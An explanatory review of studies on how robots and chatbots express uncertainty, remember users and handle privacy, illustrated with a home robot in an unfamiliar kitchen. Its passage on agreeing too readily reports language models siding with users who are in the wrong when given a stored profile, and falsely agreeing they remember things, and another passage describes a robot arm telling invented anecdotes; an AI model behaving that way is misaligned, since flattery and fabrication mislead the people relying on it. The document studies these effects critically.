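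Another part of the quiz is closer to the case of a robot saying it knows a person better than its surroundings. On quick-fire questions, an AI could answer without consulting its team, and the team could mute it. Players began with no information about the AIs but muted them up to 30% more often on topics where the AIs did badly, such as music. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have with the AIs left on. People can therefore work out that an adviser is better at some subjects than others just by watching it.

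Gor and colleagues calculate that 73% of decisions to mute the AI came after the best moment, when it might already have lost points for the team, and 18% came too early. An AI that accurately said "I'm better at literature than music" might have saved some of those points, though the tournament didn't include one. This is the best argument for a robot telling her on the first morning that it knows her habits better than it knows the kitchen, since she would otherwise learn this from several mornings of mistakes.

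Software can tell people what to check instead of stating its confidence. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a program that lists the most doubtful details in a language model's long answer, explains what might be wrong with each, and suggests how to check it. They compared it with labels that rated the support for each sentence as low, medium or high. Each of the 18 participants used both and could make only five checks per answer.

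People spent an average of 1.75 of their five checks on error-free statements when they had the labels, compared with 0.13 when they had U-Lens. With U-Lens, they also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29 and found the work less demanding. They were right about whether statements were correct 72.5% of the time, compared with 62.5% with the labels, but with so few participants this difference was not statistically significant.

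U-Lens differs from the labels in several ways, so Mei and colleagues can't say which of its features saved the time. Six participants also worried that its list broke up their reading, and one admitted not reading the unmarked parts very carefully. A robot that says "please check the second shelf" could similarly lead someone to miss a mistake on the first.

### What the woman can do instead

The woman can almost always tell the robot whether she wants toast or porridge for breakfast, which is better than relying on its guess, so a confidence score can only save her the trouble of answering.

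If she unpacked the boxes, a low score can prompt her to try to remember where she put the cups. If her son unpacked them, she can still open the doors until she finds the cups, though that will take longer. In that case, "I'm not sure" is useful because it prompts her to look, provided she doesn't replace the robot's guess with a worse one of her own.

She also has to trust her own knowledge enough to use it. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) cites an experiment in which people became less confident in themselves when an AI became less accurate, because they made more mistakes with it and received more negative feedback. After a week of opening the wrong cupboards on the robot's advice, the woman might doubt her own memory of where she put the cups, even if her memory had become more reliable than that advice.

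## What experiments with robots have found

A home robot often works in the same room as the person it serves. If it misjudges where the worktop ends, it may drop a cup on the floor, but the person can often see the mistake coming and stop the robot or take the cup. Someone using a text assistant, by contrast, usually sees only the finished answer.

A robot's movements also affect how confident it looks, whether or not its designer intended this. In *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) point out that a robot that always moves the same way may look more certain than it is. If the robot reaches for a cupboard in the flat as smoothly as it did in the old house, she may assume it knows what is inside.

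### Taking over from the robot

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) tested whether a robot's report about itself helps people decide when to take over. In the experiment, 155 people recruited online guided a simulated robot across a map about 30 squares long. The map showed only the robot's immediate area and the places it had already explored. A crater ended the task, and debris knocked the robot off course, but only when it was driving itself. People could take the controls, hand them back or abort the task at any time.

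Before some tasks, the robot gave a report such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal." It chose one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good", based on the outcome factor from FaMSeC, which it calculated from 100 simulated trips. For some participants, the program instead picked the label at random.

Bonus payments gave participants a reason to weigh whether to take over from the robot. They started each task with five points and lost all five if the robot fell into a crater, three if they aborted, and a tenth of a point for each move they made themselves, so driving 30 squares by hand lost them as many points as aborting. If their only options were to abort or leave everything to the robot, they should have aborted only when its chance of failing was above 60%.

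People failed fewer tasks with genuine reports than with no reports. They also aborted more tasks, so some of the prevented failures may have become aborts instead of successes. The statistical test also treated every task as independent, although each person did about eight, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

People made more of the moves themselves when the robot's confidence report was "bad" or "very bad", and left more to the robot when it was "good" or "very good". This could help because debris didn't affect their own driving, so they had a better option when the robot's confidence was low.

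However, people tended to follow the reports even when the labels were random. They had only a few tasks in which to notice the randomness, compared with 50 trials in Li and Steyvers' experiment on learning to correct an adviser's confidence. On her first morning in the flat, the woman would have had no experience of the robot's reports, so a badly calibrated one could easily mislead her about the kitchen.

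Trust ratings were slightly higher with genuine reports, but the difference was not statistically significant. How well the robot drove had a much larger effect on trust. Conlon and colleagues also warn that a report given before a long task can go out of date.

There is also some evidence from physical robots. Israelsen and colleagues report similar results from an experiment in which people could see the consequences of success and failure. The same research group carried out much of this work, so the studies aren't fully independent.

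*I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) considers operators in fields such as space exploration who may not be experts in robotics. Its title also suggests a problem with the labels in the online study. "Very bad confidence" meant that the robot expected to do badly, but a listener could think the robot had no idea how it would do. The woman should carry the teapot herself if the robot expects to drop it, but she might only need to stand nearby if the robot doesn't know whether it will.

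### When a robot seems too sure

Schömbs, Pareek and colleagues (2024), in *Robot-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 36 people work beside a real robot arm at a mock pill-packing station. In the scenario, an accident at the factory might have left some pills defective. The robot showed how confident it was that each box was safe, and the participant decided whether to ship the package or send it for more testing.

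Half the participants saw this confidence on a phone attached to the arm, as a grid of small pill boxes with some highlighted. The others had to judge it from the arm's movements. At 19% confidence, the arm hovered over the box for almost five seconds and then carried it slowly. At 100%, it picked up the box immediately and moved nearly twice as fast.

Each participant packed three batches of ten boxes. The robot's confidence was mostly low in one batch, mostly 90% or more in another, and always 100% in the third. Because defective pills could harm someone, Schömbs and colleagues counted shipping a box as correct only at 100% confidence. In the 100% batch, 12 of the 18 people who relied on the robot's movement shipped all ten boxes, compared with seven of the 18 who had the screen. Six people with the screen changed their minds during that batch, while nobody in the movement group did. Several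 participants said that a robot that was always 100% confident seemed overconfident, which made them trust it less.

People with the screen came closer to shipping the number of packages the rule called for, although the previous result seems to favour movement. They shipped an average of 4.7 packages per batch, compared with 7.0 for people who relied on movement. Someone who followed the rule exactly would have shipped ten from one batch and none from the other two, an average of 3.3.

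They also made finer distinctions. Most described setting a threshold, usually between 90% and 95%, whereas people in the movement group described the robot as either confident or not. That isn't surprising, because at 95% confidence the arm hovered for only 0.3 seconds. In an earlier video test of the same movements, people nearly always recognised low confidence but correctly identified high and complete confidence only about half the time.

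A pause might be enough when a home robot is unsure about a cup. But it would be a poor way to tell the woman that the robot is 95% sure it has brought the right pills, because she could easily miss the pause, and a 5% chance of the wrong pills matters.

Neither the robot's confidence nor how the robot displayed it significantly affected overall trust. The researchers had chosen the confidence values in advance, and participants never found out whether the robot was right. The experiment therefore tested how people respond to apparent confidence, not whether they learn to rely on a well-calibrated robot.

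### Doubt that makes a robot more believable

A robot that admits doubt may become more persuasive. In 2013, Khemlani, Gartenberg and colleagues reported two experiments on this in *Uncertainty can increase explanatory credibility*. They told students that they would talk to a humanoid robot called Lucas over the internet, but all of Lucas's responses were recordings.

The students read problems aloud to Lucas. In one, James strengthens his heart if he does regular aerobic exercise, but he has not strengthened it. Lucas then offered an explanation, for example that James was born with a heart defect. For half the students, Lucas looked confident and began with phrases such as "That's easy." For the others, it furrowed its brow and began with phrases such as "Hmm, that's a tough one." The explanations were otherwise the same.

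The 38 students in the first experiment accepted 75% of the explanations from the uncertain Lucas and 63% from the confident one. In the second experiment, 45 students also found explanations more acceptable when Lucas expressed doubt. Doubt did not have this effect on deductions, which follow logically from the problem, such as the conclusion that James did not exercise regularly. Khemlani and colleagues suggest that Lucas's hesitation made it seem to have thought harder and considered alternatives. This would matter more for an explanation, since several might be possible.

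The evidence isn't strong. The first result was only just statistically significant, and about half the students realised they were watching recordings, although the effect remained after the researchers allowed for this. The findings are still a warning for designers, because Lucas's doubt was scripted and didn't depend on whether its explanation was right. If the robot in the flat says, "Hmm, I'm not sure, but I think your son moved the cups because that shelf is loose," its doubt could make the woman more likely to believe its explanation.

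This result seems to conflict with the finding, described earlier, that people relied on only 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". One possible reason, which neither experiment tested, is that those answers were to factual questions, whereas Lucas's was a plausible story for which the students had no obvious alternative. A designer could reduce the risk by having the robot say only "I don't know why the cups have moved" unless it has evidence for an explanation.

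### Reading doubt from movement

Hough and Schlangen (2017), in *It's Not What You Do, It's How You Do It*, built a robot arm whose movements depended on how confident it was. The arm picked up puzzle pieces when someone described them in German. After each word, a program updated the probability that the speaker meant each piece. The robot's confidence was the gap between the two highest probabilities, so if these were 0.5 and 0.3, it was 0.2.

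In one version, the arm moved faster when it was more confident, and waited above the piece for

$$t = 3 \times (1 - \text{confidence})$$

seconds. With a confidence of 0.2, it waited 2.4 seconds. In the other version, its speed and waiting time were fixed, and it showed doubt only by changing course when the speaker corrected it.

Twelve students watched videos of both versions and rated how confident the robot seemed. Hough and Schlangen left out the ratings of one student who didn't follow the instructions. The correlation between the remaining ratings and the robot's own confidence was 0.73 when its speed and waiting time varied, and 0.40 when they didn't. The students could judge roughly how unsure the robot was, whereas the people packing pills mostly noticed only whether it was unsure. This may be because the students only had to watch and rate the robot. The woman is more like the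 people packing pills, because she is also trying to get breakfast.

Bector and colleagues propose a more detailed scheme, based partly on a vocabulary for describing how humans move. It divides the velocity of the robot's hand into movement towards or away from an object and movement around it. If $\mathbf{v}$ is the velocity and $\hat{\mathbf{g}}$ is an arrow of length 1 pointing at the object, the speed of approach is

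$$\rho = \mathbf{v} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{g}}$$

The hand's approach speed is positive when the hand moves closer, negative when it retreats, and zero when it stays at the same distance. A hand moving at 5 centimetres a second might be approaching at 4 and moving sideways at 3. In the scheme, approaching expresses commitment to the action, and moving sideways expresses an attempt to get a better look.

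A direct approach is meant to express confidence, and an approach with sideways looks is meant to express curiosity. Repeated pauses and retreats are meant to express hesitance, and a sudden retreat with a shiver is meant to express fear.

Bector and colleagues showed 55 people computer animations of these four movements. The most common answer for each movement was the intended one, which 47 people chose for confidence, 29 for curiosity, 34 for hesitance and 38 for fear. The most common mistakes were taking curiosity for hesitance and hesitance for fear. These figures may be too high because participants saw all four movements together and had all four names to choose from, so they could match some by elimination.

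When participants compared two animations of the hesitant movement, 54 of the 55 thought that five retreats looked more hesitant than one. Changing how sharply the arm retreated made no clear difference.

Distinguishing curiosity from hesitance could help the woman in the flat decide whether to step in. If the robot is looking at a jar from several sides, she can wait, because it may identify the jar without her. If it keeps reaching for the jar and pulling back, it may need help. But a designer set these movements by hand, and the scheme does not yet calculate them from a robot's actual uncertainty, so she can't infer from a hesitant movement what the robot has measured.

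### Whether movement can show what the robot is unsure of

A pause can show which object is causing the difficulty, but it is much harder to show what the difficulty is. If the robot hovers in front of the left-hand cupboard, the woman can tell that the problem involves that cupboard.

Hough and Schlangen's arm could be unsure which piece the speaker meant for several reasons. The speech recogniser might have misheard a word, the camera might have confused green with blue, or the speaker might have asked for "the T" when there were two T-shaped pieces. Any of these could narrow the gap in likelihood between the top two pieces, and the arm would slow down in the same way each time, so the speaker would have to guess whether to repeat the instruction or describe the piece differently.

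The same problem arises if the robot in the flat holds a spoon over a bowl and waits. It may be unsure whether the bowl contains sugar, which is doubt about the surroundings, or whether the woman wants any, which is doubt about her. The pause looks the same in both cases. If the robot is unsure whether she still gets up at half past seven, there is no object for it to hover over.

Bector and colleagues describe earlier work by Kwon and colleagues, whose robot used movement to show both what it was trying to do and the physical reason it couldn't. For example, a robot might show that a pan is too heavy by trying to lift it and failing. But Bector and colleagues note that a robot can be physically able to do something and still be unsure what it is looking at.

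To settle the matter of the sugar, the robot could hold the spoon over the bowl and ask her either "Is this sugar?" or "Do you want sugar?" The spoon's position would show which bowl it meant, so it wouldn't have to describe the bowl. She would know from the question whether to tell it what was in the bowl or whether she wanted sugar.

### A robot that reports from another room

The woman can't learn anything from the robot's movements if it is in another room. In *Bridging the Awareness Gap*, Zhao, Duggi and Yuan (2026) tested spoken updates with two real robots in a laboratory. Stretch, a wheeled robot with an arm, fetched water, chips or fruit from another room while Pepper, a humanoid robot, stayed with the participant.

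Each of the 30 participants tried two versions. In one, the robots gave no updates while Stretch worked, and reported a problem only if the task finally failed. In the other, Pepper announced stages such as searching and grasping, and showed progress on its tablet. If something went wrong, Pepper told the participant and asked whether Stretch should try again.

Most participants (83%) liked the version with updates best. With updates, participants' average rating for how well they understood the system rose from 3.1 to 4.3 out of 5, and their average rating for its dependability rose from 3.4 to 4.2. The updates didn't clearly change the total time, which averaged 187 seconds with them and 196 without. Success rates were similar, at 90% with updates and 87% without.

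When participants received updates, they spent 85% of Stretch's working time looking at something related to the task, compared with 16% when they didn't. Zhao and colleagues treat this as a benefit because people stayed engaged. But at the average working times, each person spent about 116 seconds paying attention instead of 26, an extra minute and a half to get a snack, and most updates only let them follow along. That is a drawback if the woman would rather read while she waits for her tea.

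Asking permission to try again has the same problem. When Stretch gave no updates, it tried again without asking and succeeded about as often. If a robot spoke only when doing so would change what someone does, it would report only the failures that person can help with. Zhao and colleagues didn't test a version that announced only failures, but they suggest it for future work.

Pepper's reports were also simpler than statements of confidence, because they described what had happened. To say "I've opened three cupboards and haven't found the cups," the robot only needs to have recorded what it did and recognised that the cups weren't there. It doesn't need a calibrated probability. But it can say this only after opening the wrong cupboards.

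Participants used the robots for one short session, so a talking humanoid was probably still new to them. Zhao and colleagues call for longer studies in real homes, which could show whether people still want every update after several weeks and still listen to the updates.

### Doubt about a person and doubt about a place

Some of these experiments are closer than others to the situation in the flat. Only two of those in the table had people work with a physically present robot, and only some based the robot's apparent doubt on anything it had measured.

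| Experiment | What people saw | What determined the robot's report or behaviour | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and colleagues, navigation task | A simulated robot, online | Simulated trips, or chance | Reaching a goal |
| Schömbs and colleagues | A real arm, in person | Values chosen by researchers | Whether pills were safe |
| Khemlani and colleagues | Recordings of a robot | A script | Answers to reasoning problems |
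| Hough and Schlangen | Videos of a real arm | The robot's own probabilities | Which piece the speaker meant |
| Bector and colleagues | Computer animations | Settings chosen by researchers | An object in front of the arm |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two real robots, in person | Recorded stages and failures | Fetching an object |

None of these experiments separated doubt about a person from doubt about a place. Hough and Schlangen came closest. Their robot could be unsure because of what someone had said or what its camera saw, but it combined both kinds of doubt in one confidence figure.

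The sugar bowl would make a simple first test. A robot could hold a spoon over the bowl, in some trials because it couldn't identify the contents and in others because it didn't know whether the participant took sugar. Researchers could see whether participants told it what was in the bowl or what they wanted, both when the robot asked a question aloud and when it didn't.

Testing the claim "I know your habits better than I know this kitchen" would be harder. None of the robots in these experiments had a long record of the participants' habits to compare with its knowledge of the room. Researchers would need to keep a robot with people until it could predict them well, then move it to a kitchen it had never seen.

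## What happens when a robot says it knows someone

If the robot says "I know your habits better than I know this kitchen", theSentence could affect the woman whether or not it is true. It might flatter her, reassure her that the robot hasn't forgotten her in the move, or remind her that a machine has been recording her breakfasts for a year. If she likes the robot more as a result, she may check its work less, even in the kitchen, where she has the most reason to check it.

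### Robots that remember what people tell them

*Effects of Contingent Robot Response to the Situatedness of Human-Robot Interactions*, a doctoral thesis (Jensen, 2018), tested a very small act of recall. A humanoid robot talked 52 people through building a Lego figure and asked each whether they liked playing with Lego. In one version, it also remarked on the weather and ended by recalling the answer: "You said before that you liked playing with Legos. Did you enjoy it?" In the other, it left out the weather and ended by saying that Lego was good exercise for the brain.

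On a five-point scale, people rated the robot that recalled their answer 0.36 points more aware of their actions. On seven-point scales, they rated it 0.87 points more social and 0.63 points more interactive. They did not rate it clearly higher for competence, reliability, knowledge or intelligence. The differences for "social" and "interactive" were only just statistically significant, and people rated nine traits, so either difference could be due to chance. The remark about the weather may also have contributed to the differences.

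Taken at face value, these ratings suggest that people can enjoy a robot's company more without thinking it is better at its job. But after six experiments, Jensen warns that the more aware a robot appears, the more people expect it to perceive, understand and do, so they may overestimate it. In one experiment, a mobile robot helped people find things in an office. Continuous directions such as "more to the right" helped them search, but people who still did badly gave the robot lower ratings, which Jensen takes to mean they held it responsible.

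*Not Forgotten* (Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer effect of recall on trust. People, mostly students, gave six personal details, including their name, comfort food and usual morning drink. A week later, 43 of them watched two videos of a robot head called Kim. In one, Kim gave everyone the same suggestions, such as pizza. In the other, it used their details, for example by suggesting ramen and mentioning that this was their comfort food.

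When Kim recalled details about participants, ratings of its trustworthiness rose by 0.62 standard deviations and ratings of its warmth by 0.56, both medium-sized effects. Ratings of how disturbing Kim seemed didn't change. But the researchers had entered the details into Kim's memory by hand, so the experiment doesn't show how people react when a robot misremembers. The participants had also supplied every detail themselves, whereas the woman may not know what her robot has noticed.

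Neither experiment combined recall with an admission of ignorance, so neither can show whether "I know your habits" raises trust more than "I don't know this kitchen" lowers it. Researchers could test this by having a robot say both, just one (each in turn) or neither, then counting how often people check the drink and how often they check the cupboard. If saying both works as intended, people will check the cupboard more and the drink less. If they check both less, the claim to know their habits has raised trust more than the admission has lowered it.

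### Talk that builds closeness

Designers can also try to make a robot seem friendlier by having it talk about itself. In *From Small Talk to Rapport*, Pineda, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had 50 people sort pipe fittings in a mock factory while a robot arm sorted pipes beside them and made small talk. For half the participants, a language model rewrote the arm's remarks to include invented experiences and invented conversations with other people. The arm disclosed something about itself in 46% of its remarks to these participants, compared with 17% of its remarks to the others.

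People told the more talkative arm less about themselves, although the researchers had expected them to share more. After allowing for background and experience, they also rated their teamwork with it about 0.9 points lower on a seven-point scale, and their coordination with it about 0.9 points lower on a five-point scale. Their sense of personal connection did not clearly differ overall. These figures are uncertain because the study had only 50 people and each analysis included several background variables. Pineda and colleagues do not report whether either group sorted fittings faster or more accurately.

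In interviews, some participants called the small talk insincere. One person stopped talking to the arm because "it's just gonna share what I say to like another worker later on". Another found that it ran out of details when asked more about what other people had told it.

When the robot in the flat says "I don't know which cupboard the cups are in", it is also telling the woman something about itself, but she can use the information. If she asks which cupboards it has tried, it can answer from its records, whereas it has no records to draw on if she asks about an anecdote it invented.

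A robot might tell someone "I know you well" because its predictions about them have been right often enough, or because a designer thought the phrase would make them feel at home. The person can't tell which from the wording, but a tester could find out with the causal test described earlier.

### Agreeing too readily

If a language model writes the robot's sentences, a stored profile of the woman might make the robot too quick to agree with her. Jain, Park and colleagues tested this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), using two weeks of chatbot conversations from each of 38 US students. They gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each account ended by asking whether the writer had been wrong, and they measured how often a model's reply suggested no fault.

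Without information about a student, Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault 30% of the time, compared with 36% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 73% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Adding a memory profile of the student raised these rates by an estimated 45, 33 and 16 percentage points respectively. GPT 5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change. When the first three models had the student's conversations instead of a profile, the increases were only 2 to 12 points. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest this instruction may have mattered more than the information about the student.

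In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted agreement as inappropriate only when the user was wrong or their claim needed qualifying. Across 14 models, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points when a one-paragraph profile of an invented user came just before that user's message. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user made little difference, so the extra text alone didn't cause the increase.

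If the woman says she put the cups in the left-hand cupboard, but the robot saw her son put them in the right-hand one, it should tell her, even if her profile records that she dislikes being contradicted. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that designers may need to leave profiles out of tasks that call for correction. The robot could use her profile to choose breakfast but not to report where things are.

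She might also be wrong about what she has told the robot. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for personalised chatbots, includes cases where a model agrees that it remembers something that isn't in its memory. If she says "I told you I'd given up milk" and the robot has no record of this, it should say so rather than falsely apologise for forgetting, and then ask whether she wants milk today.

### Seeing what a system has stored

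People are often curious about a system's model of them. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes an early test in which 19 people, mostly students or researchers, used a chatbot with a panel beside it. The panel showed the chatbot's guesses about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with a confidence figure for each. In one version, they could change a guess and have the chatbot answer again.

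After six exchanges, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Nine people found the panel interesting, but five said seeing these guesses was uncomfortable and seven worried about privacy. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurate its model of them was.

Showing people the model also let them discover problems with it. One man learned that the chatbot was suggesting dresses because it had classified him as a woman. A woman got better answers after changing her gender to male in the model, which made her trust the chatbot less. People could not discover such problems if a robot said only "I know you well".

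In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 ChatGPT users inferences that a program had drawn from their past conversations, with links to the messages each inference was based on. The participants rated 215 inferences, with an average comfort of 4 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one.

Participants were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, giving them an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for those that were intrusive but unsurprising. One participant, seeing that the program had inferred a habit from a single request, wanted to reply, "I only asked you one time."

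Monteiro and colleagues distinguish between remembering what someone said and inferring something from it. The woman may be happy for the robot to remember that she asks for decaffeinated tea after lunch, but not for it to infer that she sleeps badly. When the robot says "I know you well", it suggests that it has made such inferences without telling her what they are.

She may not even know what the robot remembers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had stored about 80 users and found that the system had created 96% of them without being asked. Most (84%) were grounded directly in what users had said, but 52% contained psychological insights about the users. A robot that stored memories this way could be accurate and still surprise her.

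### Who else is listening

Everyone in the room can hear what a robot says. If a plumber is working in the kitchen when the robot tells a woman, "You usually go out at ten on Tuesdays," he learns when her flat will be empty. If it says, "I've brought your pills, as I do every morning," he learns that she takes medication. He learns almost nothing about her from "I don't know which cupboard the cups are in." When other people are present, the robot can leave out what it knows about her and still say what it doesn't know about the kitchen.

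None of these experiments put a visitor in the room. The closest evidence comes from Pineda and colleagues' participant, who worried that the robot arm would repeat things to another worker. *Co-STAR* (2026), a one-week trial of a therapy robot in the homes of people with dementia, reports a similar worry from a participant called Julia, who asked, "Is my name going to be everywhere?"

People's comfort also depends on who receives the information. Monteiro and colleagues' participants rated their comfort with the chatbot company using an inference to improve conversations at an average of 3.75 out of 5, but their comfort with advertisers using it at 2.58. A visitor is very different from an advertiser, but the woman could likewise be happy for her robot to know when she gets up without wanting her neighbour to hear it.

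As a simple rule, the robot could avoid mentioning her habits when it hears an unfamiliar voice, unless she asks. It could show them on a screen only she can see, or wait. It will sometimes miss a quiet visitor or someone listening on the phone, so it should be more careful about mentioning her pills and the times she is out, even when it thinks she is alone.

She should also be able to change the rule, such as by letting a regular carer hear about her breakfast but not her sleep. In *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (2025), versions of a robot coach that gave people control had average trust ratings of 4.46 and 4.81, compared with 3.96 and 4.10 for versions that didn't. The version rated 4.10 had high transparency, which suggests that telling people what a robot does with their information is not enough. However, the versions differed in how proactive the robot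 was, so control may not explain the whole difference.

### A claim she can check

The robot could replace "I know you well" with "I have made your tea 200 times and you corrected me twice." The person can then ask when she corrected it, compare the answer with her own memory, and object if the robot has missed a correction. She can't check "I know you well" this way because it doesn't specify what the robot has got right.

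The robot should say "you corrected me twice" rather than "I was wrong twice", because she may not mention every mistake, as with the toast. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) found that software agents with memory mentioned people's personal attributes about four times as often as agents without it. People didn't correct most of these mentions, though many may have been right.

The robot also has to record when a person doesn't answer a question, or it could cite a specific statement that the person never made. In Jensen's Lego experiment, the script treated people who hadn't answered the question as if they had said no, so the robot would tell them, "You said before that you didn't like playing with Legos."

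An accurate record can also mislead. If both corrections came in the past week, the robot has been wrong on at least two of the last seven mornings, which the figure of two in 200 doesn't show, so the robot should mention recent corrections separately. It should also report only on the task it is about to do.

If the robot's record differs from her memory, making the robot friendlier may not help. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) reports an experiment in which a family healthcare robot contradicted someone's memory. Changing how transparent and sociable the robot was had no significant effect on trust. Letting her see and correct the entry would be more useful, though she can't be expected to remember 200 cups of tea. If she has only the robot's log to go by, she can only check the robot's claim against its own records.

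The exact count may also bother her, because it reveals that the robot has logged every cup and complaint. Aschenbrenner and colleagues describe Dorri and Zwick's concern that a machine keeps a complete record while its user naturally forgets, which can feel like surveillance. The count would at least be less surprising if the robot told her at the start what it counts and let her delete it. "You corrected me twice" could still sound like a reproach, so the robot should probably say it only when she asks how well it knows her tea.

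### The case for warmth

Companionship may be part of a home robot's purpose, especially with an older person who lives alone. If she enjoys hearing that the robot remembers her, that is a benefit even if it doesn't help her decide what to check. A record of corrections could be accurate and useful but make the robot seem like an auditor to her.

Some evidence suggests that people value this kind of attention. Aschenbrenner and colleagues describe an experiment by Kasap and Magnenat-Thalmann in which a robot tutor with a memory kept people more engaged over several sessions than one without. In the dementia trial, a participant, Ray, dismissed the robot when its replies seemed scripted, saying, "It can't think...it's a machine." *Co-STAR* recommends continuous personalisation, quicker and less scripted responses, and clear privacy protections, partly because people may use a robot more if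 they trust it.

But someone with dementia may be less able to notice when a robot claims to know more about her than it does, or to check its count against her memory. That is a reason to base the robot's warmth on things it has recorded. It could ask, "Milk and no sugar, as usual?" By asking this, the robot shows her that it remembers, reveals very little to a visitor, and lets her correct it with one word. It also doesn't claim to know the kitchen, so it can then ask where the cups are.
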